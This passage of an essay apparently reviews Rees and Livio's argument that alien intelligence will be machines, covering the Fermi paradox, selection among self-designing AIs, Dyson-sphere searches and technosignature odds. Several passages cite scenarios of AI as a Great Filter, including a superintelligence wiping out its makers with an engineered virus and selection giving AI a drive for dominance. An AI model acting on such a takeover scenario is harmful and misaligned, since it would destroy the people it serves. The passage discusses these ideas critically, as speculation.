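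The claim about natural selection is doubtful. Selection requires only that things make copies, that the copies vary, and that some variants leave more copies than others. The philosopher Maarten Boudry points out in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that it works in silicon as well as in carbon. Suppose the galaxy has a million machine civilizations, each in one planetary system, and all but one stay there. If the exception doubles its settlements every million years, which requires no aggression, it has as many as all the others together after 20 million years, and about a billion after 30 million.

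Rees and Livio could reply that machines will design their successors, so chance mutations will no longer matter. This would change how evolution works, but it probably wouldn't end selection. Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares ordinary Darwinian evolution with two alternatives. In the first, agents learn and pass on what they have learned. In the second, they also generate and test variants of themselves, and they adapt fastest when learning works well enough. If these agents aim at the wrong target, they reach it sooner, but selection acting on real outcomes can eventually correct the population. Lo and Zhao warn that this correction may be slow, but the delay should matter little over a billion years.

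A second model is more favourable to Rees and Livio. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, treats evolution as a branching tree of programs that design their successors. A program's fitness is the computing power that humans allocate to its descendants. Fitness need not rise in this model and can even fall towards zero, so a line of machines could design itself away from whatever selection favours. Harris also proves that fitness converges on the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of unchanging copies of itself. Alien machines would have no humans to allocate resources, so the nearest equivalent of fitness would be the number of descendants. If some machines could copy themselves faithfully, expansionist designs would probably come to dominate.

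A civilization could prevent this by strictly controlling all copying. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide what reproduces, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. According to HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, they recommend complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems on Earth. A machine that stays in one place could act as its own breeder, but this would be much harder for one that has spread across the galaxy, since an order takes about 100,000 years to cross the galactic disk.

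Even so, selection wouldn't necessarily make machines belligerent. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) examined the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will give AI systems a drive for dominance, and found it unconvincing as it stands. Selection might even favour silence. In *Too Damned Quiet?*, Kent (2011) suggested that species which advertise themselves tend to die out, leaving the discreet ones. This seems a better explanation of quiet aliens than Rees and Livio's, although it requires something dangerous enough to wipe out the noisy ones, which a galaxy of contemplative machines wouldn't contain.

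One candidate is a probe that preys on other probes. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers how mutations might produce such predators and set off natural selection on a galactic scale. But the simulations in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) left large numbers of prey probes across the galaxy, so the paper concludes that predation is at best a weak answer to the Fermi paradox.

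### One expansionist is enough

Quietness explains the silence only if practically every civilization is quiet. If each of the 100,000 machine civilizations from the calculation above has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming expansionist, we should expect about ten expansionists, and the chance that there are none is about 1 in 22,000. For at least an even chance of none, each civilization's chance of becoming expansionist would have to be below about 1 in 140,000.

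Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They define loud aliens as those that expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy. They fitted a model of loud aliens to humanity's apparently early arrival and the lack of visible alien regions in the sky. If loud civilizations grow out of quiet ones, we can expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if the chance of that change is below about one in 10,000. This estimate depends on their explanation of why humans are early, but the objection to universal quietness does not.

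Expansion might also require few resources. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, and it could cross the galactic disk in about ten million years. One probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach every star system within 100 light-years. Ivliev is answering Sergey Popov, who argued that rational AI would see no point in a galactic empire if the main motives were prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees about empires, but argues that a rational machine that values its survival would still want backups around other stars.

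He expects the backups to be small and inconspicuous, so a civilization could expand without becoming easy to detect. This helps Rees and Livio with the Fermi paradox, because an empty-looking sky is then weaker evidence of an empty galaxy. But it also lowers d in the odds calculation, which gives them less reason to expect that the first civilization we detect will be a machine one.

### Destroyed or solitary

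Garrett's 2024 paper offers a grimmer solution, in which AI is the Great Filter. Biological species would use AI in weapons before they could control it, and AI-driven decisions might escalate a conflict into nuclear war. A superintelligence might also wipe out its makers, for example by releasing an engineered virus. Settling several planets would spread the risk, but Garrett thinks AI advances faster than spaceflight and civilizations usually collapse before they can settle other planets. He estimates that civilizations communicate for only 100 to 200 years, which under his Drake equation assumptions leaves one or two communicating in the galaxy at a time. If he is right, any civilization we detected would probably be biological and close to its end.

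A nuclear war could destroy both the machines and their makers. But a superintelligence that had killed its makers would still exist, and Centauri Dreams objects that our searches should detect its activities. Garrett takes the absence of such machines as further support for a filter, but he gives little reason why a superintelligence would perish after killing its makers. In his 2025 paper, he prefers an explanation that avoids this problem, in which the machines survive but soon become undetectable to us.

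In Hand's scenario, the machines survive and stay at home. He considers three motives for exploring: resources, freedom and curiosity. A superintelligence would largely have satisfied its desire for freedom and its curiosity while becoming superintelligent, and one planetary system might hold enough matter and energy for any calculation it wanted to run. An immortal machine that repairs itself does not need to reproduce. It would have to move when its star began to die, perhaps to a long-lived red dwarf, but after that it could stay there and send out robots when it wanted to test an idea.

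A single machine that never copies itself would escape natural selection, so Hand's picture supports Rees and Livio better than their own general claim does. They also suggest in Nautilus that an alien intelligence might be one integrated mind rather than a society. But Hand explains only why one such machine might stay at home, and he says only that this "may be" the common fate of thinking machines. If even a few left to find more resources or make backups, the paradox would return.

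### Motives that nobody can fathom

Both articles end by concluding that the intelligences SETI might find will not be biological, will not remain on the surface of their home planet, and will have intentions we cannot fathom. The third conclusion is hard to reconcile with the answer to the Fermi paradox, because if we have no idea what the machines want, we cannot say how likely they are to be quiet. Rees and Livio can claim only that quiet machines are possible, which is roughly what they said in 2021.

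Livio went further on Science Friday when he compared humans to worms, because saying that alien machines would be indifferent to us is also a claim about their motives. Livio might reply that we can guess how much attention such beings would pay us without understanding their aims. But his comparison relies on how humans treat worms, and the machines are supposed to be unfathomable because human behaviour is a poor guide to theirs.

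### Benevolent AI and conscious machines

Rees and Livio say little about AI on Earth. In Nautilus, the change to machines begins with settlers on Mars, who would redesign themselves with genetic and cyborg technology because they would be so badly adapted to the planet. Rees and Livio expect the fastest changes to happen away from Earth and "certainly wouldn't wish for" them here. They add that our survival may depend on ensuring that AI on Earth stays "benevolent". They do not explain how to do this, and they leave the warning out of the Scientific American article.

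Rees and Livio then ask whether the machines would be conscious, which they consider more than a semantic question. If the machines are "zombies", with superhuman abilities but no inner life, we would not value their experiences as we value our own, and a posthuman future would be bleak. If they are conscious, Rees and Livio think we should "surely welcome the prospect of their future hegemony". Garrett also worries about a universe without consciousness, but he draws the opposite practical conclusion, calling for strict global regulation of AI.

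Consciousness alone seems too little to justify the welcome. It would mean that the machines' lives could go well or badly for them, but they might still be miserable, and they might not be kind to anyone else. A conscious AI that exterminated humanity would still have done something terrible. A better case for the welcome would require that the machines live good lives and treat humans decently. Rees and Livio cannot promise decent treatment, since they also say that we cannot understand the motives of such minds.

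The bleak half of their view is more plausible, at least if unconscious machines replace everyone. If the machines only worked alongside people, conscious life would continue, and the machines' lack of an inner life might be no loss. It might even be an advantage, because nobody would have to worry about the machines suffering.

These questions may become pressing well before "one or two more centuries" have passed. Garrett wrote in 2025 that AI with human-level cognitive abilities might arrive before the end of the decade. In 2026 Benjamin Todd reviewed recent forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. Lo and Zhao recount that in September of that year, about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In about 88 hours the agents found a proof that a smooth external force can make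 the equations break down in a finite time, and they spent another 17 hours checking it by computer.

Matching human abilities is a smaller step than replacing humans, so AI that does the first soon need not do the second soon. Even if AI replaced humans early, the argument about aliens would barely change, because a century or two is a small part of 10,000 years of organic technology. Early replacement would matter much more for the warning about benevolent AI, which would then apply to people alive today.

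## What a search for alien technology could find

Astronomers can test some of these ideas, because machines that transmit at high power or use a lot of energy should be detectable from far away. The book's reviewers say almost nothing about the contents of chapter 12, "The Hunt for Intelligence: The Searches", but Livio describes his expectations in his two articles with Rees.

### Signals and by-products

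Radio has dominated the search since 1959, when Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed it as the best way to detect other civilizations. A receiver splits radio waves into a huge number of narrow channels, and software looks for a channel much stronger than its neighbours. Natural sources spread their power over many channels, so a signal about one hertz wide can only be technological, according to Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022) in *The Case for Technosignatures*. The technology could still be human. One candidate signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, turned out to be human interference.

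Optical searches such as LaserSETI look for laser light, often in flashes that briefly outshine the sender's star. Lingam and Loeb (2018), in *Relative Likelihood of Success in the Searches for Primitive versus Intelligent Extraterrestrial Life*, cite an estimate that pulses from present-day lasers could be about 10,000 times brighter than the Sun in visible light.

Rees and Livio would extend the search to all wavebands, including X-rays, but they doubt that we would find a message we could read. They expect a by-product of some super-complex machine, or "maybe even a malfunction". A malfunction that happened only once would be very hard to confirm, because astronomers want to detect a signal again before they believe it. The "Wow" signal, a strong burst that a radio telescope in Ohio recorded in 1977, has never reappeared. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) mentions that it may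 have had a natural cause, a flare from a magnetar (a highly magnetized dead star) that made hydrogen gas brighten suddenly. Nobody has confirmed any other radio candidate either.

Rees and Livio add that we might fail to recognize a real message, since compression makes signals look like noise. Suppose a message consists of 1,000 binary symbols, each of which is a 0 with 90% probability and a 1 with 10%, independently of the others. The information in each symbol is

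H = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

so an ideal code needs only about 469 bits for the whole message. In the original, anyone would notice the excess of zeros. In the compressed version 0s and 1s are equally common and no bit helps to predict the next, because any leftover pattern would allow the sender to shorten the message further. To a listener without the code it looks like 469 coin tosses.

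But we can notice a signal without being able to read it. Compression changes the pattern of bits but not the transmitter's power, so a signal confined to a one-hertz channel would still stand out as a spike. Such a narrow channel carries little data, though. If the signal is as strong as the background noise, the limit is one bit per second, and the 469 bits take nearly eight minutes. Machines exchanging a lot of data would use much wider channels, and a compressed signal spread over a wide channel does resemble natural static. So the warning applies mainly to traffic we overhear, and much less to a beacon meant for us to find.

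### The heat of a Dyson sphere

A civilization's energy use should be harder to hide than a message. Rees and Livio argue that a civilization powered by starlight or nuclear fusion would inevitably give off waste heat, which we could detect in the mid-infrared.

Take a Dyson sphere at Earth's distance R from a star with the Sun's luminosity L. It absorbs all the starlight and warms up until its outer surface radiates energy as fast as the star supplies it:

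L = 4πR²σT⁴

T is the sphere's temperature and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The quantity L/(4πR²) is the strength of sunlight at Earth's distance, about 1,361 watts per square metre. Dividing it by σ and taking the fourth root gives T ≈ 394 K, or about 120 °C. Earth is cooler because it absorbs sunlight on one side but radiates from its whole surface. By Wien's law, the sphere's glow peaks at a wavelength of 2,898/394 ≈ 7.4 micrometres, compared with about 0.5 micrometres for sunlight.

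A larger sphere is colder, because its temperature falls with the square root of its distance from the star. At 170 times Earth's distance from the Sun, it would be at about 30 K and glow most strongly near 100 micrometres, where a survey designed for warm spheres would miss it. This gap matters because Rees and Livio have suggested that machines might prefer the cold. Their sphere would still give off waste heat, but at wavelengths where fewer people are looking.

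Natural sources also emit infrared light. Dust around a young star, or dust from colliding planets, absorbs starlight and re-emits it as heat, as a sphere would. A dusty galaxy behind a star can look much the same. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) proposes using spectra to tell a sphere from these sources, because a sphere should have a smooth spectrum without the marks that silicates leave in the light from dust.

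### Ten candidates

The best-known recent search is Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden. In 2024 its astronomers combined three sky surveys covering about five million stars within 1,000 light-years and found seven that gave off more light than expected at 12 and 22 micrometres. All seven are red dwarfs. If partial Dyson spheres produced the extra light, they would capture 7 to 17% of their stars' light and have temperatures of 100 to 275 K. In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) added three weaker cases. The stars themselves looked ordinary, and those with spectra showed no sign of being young, as stars with so much dust usually are.

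The weak point was the WISE satellite's infrared survey. Its images blur together everything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22 (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, observed candidates D and E with JWST and found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. For D, the star supplies about 80% of the combined light at 5.6 micrometres but only about 2% at 15, so the excess infrared light comes from the galaxy. A sphere of the kind the project was designed to find would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide in the sky and would have appeared to JWST as a single point.

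In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked the others, mostly by testing whether the infrared light is centred on the star. The table combines the results.

| Candidates | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| D, E | JWST images and spectra | Background galaxies |
| G | High-resolution radio images | Background galaxy with an active black hole |
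| B, C | Archival images, and a radio source at B | Significant contamination |
| A | A radio source near the star | Probably contaminated |
| F, H, J | Archival images | Marginal signs of contamination |
| I | Archival images | No obvious contamination |

Candidate I passed the archival check, but this is only weak support for it, because the same check found nothing obviously wrong with candidate D. Candidate I was also already one of the three weaker cases.

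Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the project had expected so few coincidences. The project estimated a chance of about 1.2 in 100,000 that a suitable galaxy lies within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star. The 2024 team applied this to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both long wavelengths and got about two cases. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy was adding its light. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. That figure is too high because the project's other tests would reject many of them, but it makes seven chance alignments much less surprising. Known galaxies of the dustiest type are far too rare to account for all seven, though the counts include only galaxies brighter than most of the candidates would need.

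Corbet lists another 2024 search, by Gabriella Contardo and David Hogg, which produced 54 candidates. So far nobody has confirmed a Dyson sphere.

### Probes close to home

In Scientific American, Rees and Livio also recommended looking for alien artifacts inside the solar system. They had written in Nautilus that we can perhaps rule out visits by human-sized aliens, but that a swarm of microscopic probes could have escaped notice. A good reason to look for artifacts of any kind, given in the magazine Astronomy (2025), is that success depends less on timing. We can receive a signal only if it was sent at the right moment, but an object can remain long after its makers have gone.

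Corbet reports little direct searching for artifacts, even on the surfaces of the Moon and Mars. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter photographs the Moon at about half a metre per pixel at best, so a probe 10 centimetres across would cover one twenty-fifth of a pixel. The Moon is still a better place to look than Earth, where erosion and plate tectonics could remove all traces of a technology within a few million years. Loeb has proposed that 'Oumuamua, an interstellar object that crossed the solar system in 2017, was artificial, but other astronomers dispute this.

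Microscopic probes are a convenient hypothesis because they could always be smaller than a search can detect. Nobody has ruled them out, but that is no reason to believe they exist. Rees and Livio themselves point out that sending a radio or laser signal is easier than crossing interstellar space.

### Technosignatures against biosignatures

The Drake equation seems to imply that technosignatures are much rarer than biosignatures. Wright and colleagues write the ratio as

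N(tech) / N(bio) = f_t × L_t / L_b

where f_t is the fraction of living worlds that produce detectable technology, and L_t and L_b are how long the technology and the biosphere stay detectable. Earth's biosphere is some four billion years old and its detectable technology a few thousand years old at most, so on Earth's record L_t/L_b is about one in a million or less.

Wright and colleagues object that this ratio of technosignatures to biosignatures ties technology to the planet where it began. Machines can spread to lifeless worlds and keep working after their makers and even the biosphere have died. In 2022 the solar system had one planet with an obvious biosphere but four with transmitters on or around them (Earth, Venus, Mars and Jupiter). To allow for spreading, we can multiply the ratio by S, the average number of sites per technological species. If one living world in a million produces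 technology, and the technology lasts a quarter as long as a biosphere, technosignatures outnumber biosignatures once S passes four million. In the most extreme case they consider, spreading multiplies the number of sites by around ten billion.

They claim only that this is plausible, and it is the scenario that the Fermi paradox counts against most heavily.

Lingam and Loeb compare how many biosignatures and technosignatures astronomers could detect. JWST can study planets around perhaps 30,000 nearby stars, and only a small fraction of those planets pass in front of their stars as seen from Earth. Deliberate radio or laser signals could reach us from most of the galaxy's 100 billion stars. They assume that one living world in ten produces a communicating species, that such species last 10,000 years on average, and that our chance of intercepting a beam is one in a million. On these assumptions,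 we should detect about 0.02 technosignatures for every biosignature. The unknown chance that life starts cancels out of this ratio because both searches depend on it.

Both expected numbers are small, which the ratio alone doesn't show. Even if every star had a living planet, their figures give only about 0.6 expected biosignatures and 0.01 expected technosignatures.

The result changes enormously if technological species last longer, particularly if they also spread. With one new outpost every 10,000 years, the formula becomes

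δ ≈ 0.02 × (f_i / 0.1) × (L / 10⁴ years) × (1 + L / 10⁴ years)

where δ is the number of technosignatures detected per biosignature, f_i the fraction of living worlds that produce a communicating species and L its average lifetime.

| Living worlds that produce a communicating species | Average lifetime | Technosignatures per biosignature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 years | 0.002 |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 years | 0.04 |
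| 1 in 10 | 1 million years | 200 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10,000 years | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 billion years | 20 |

Four evolutionary steps with a 1% chance each would give odds of one in 100 million. The last row combines this rarity with the lifetimes that Rees and Livio expect of machines, and technosignatures still come out ahead. But that row assumes that each species keeps about 100,000 outposts transmitting in our direction. If the machines are quiet, as Rees and Livio suggest, we lose the best reason to expect radio and laser searches to succeed.

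Astronomers would detect planet-based artifacts such as city lights and industrial pollution less often, about once per 100,000 biosignatures, because they would have to find them on the same few nearby planets. Lingam and Loeb conclude that the search for biosignatures deserves most of the money, but that SETI may merit at least $10 million a year from the US government if technological species last more than a millennium.

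We would learn more from a single technosignature than from a single biosignature, because it would be evidence of both life and intelligence. Further technosignatures might add less, because they could all originate with the same species.

### A galaxy of modest civilizations

Corbet suggests that the galaxy contains a fair number of civilizations, but that their technology levels off only somewhat above ours, so nobody builds Dyson spheres or runs powerful beacons for millions of years. Civilizations may send out probes, but after meeting about 100 others at the same level they lose interest or start to fear what their probes might become. In an example with 100,000 civilizations and probes spreading at a thousandth of the speed of light, a civilization reaches this point after roughly 1.85 million years, when its probes have spread about 1,800 light-years and explored about 0.1% of the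 galaxy.

This picture fits the lack of Dyson spheres, but it requires all 100,000 civilizations to stop short of building them, which Corbet admits may be its weakest point. The evidence that technology is levelling off is also weak. Corbet cites slower progress in computer chips and a decline in "disruptive" research papers. He also wrote in 2025 that AI seemed far from general intelligence, but that looks doubtful after the machine proofs of 2026. Energy use could still be limited even if machines become much more intelligent.

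Corbet expects us to find such neighbours fairly soon through leakage, radio waves not meant for us. Whether we do depends almost entirely on how far away we can detect leakage. Corbet says the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope under construction, might detect a twin of Earth up to 200 parsecs (650 light-years) away. Wright and colleagues, citing some of the same research, give a range of a few parsecs for the combined radar of a planet like ours. If Corbet's 100,000 civilizations were spread evenly through the galactic disk, we would expect about ten within 200 parsecs but only about 0.0002 within five. The same uncertainty affects Rees and Livio's argument, because an accidental by-product may be no stronger than leakage.

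### What silence rules out

When a search for alien technology finds nothing, how much that lowers the odds that the technology is there depends on how likely the search was to detect it. If the chance of detection was 95%, the odds fall by a factor of 20, but if it was one in a million, they hardly change. The maxim Rees and Livio quote, that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence, is therefore true only of searches that would probably have failed anyway.

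Radio and laser searches are mostly of the second kind. If the chance of intercepting a civilization's beam is one in a million, the figure Lingam and Loeb use, we would have about a 90% chance of missing all of 100,000 transmitting civilizations. Finding no signal is stronger evidence against beacons that shine in every direction, since we could detect them without being in the path of a beam.

Infrared surveys exclude more. Lingam and Loeb mention one that searched about 100,000 galaxies for civilizations using a galaxy's worth of energy, and no case has been confirmed. If all the Hephaistos candidates are false, and if the project would have detected every Dyson sphere in its sample, then fewer than about one star in 1.7 million has one. The Milky Way could still have about 60,000. The second assumption is also too generous, because the search could miss spheres that are very cold or cover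 little of their star, and dust can make others hard to distinguish from natural sources.
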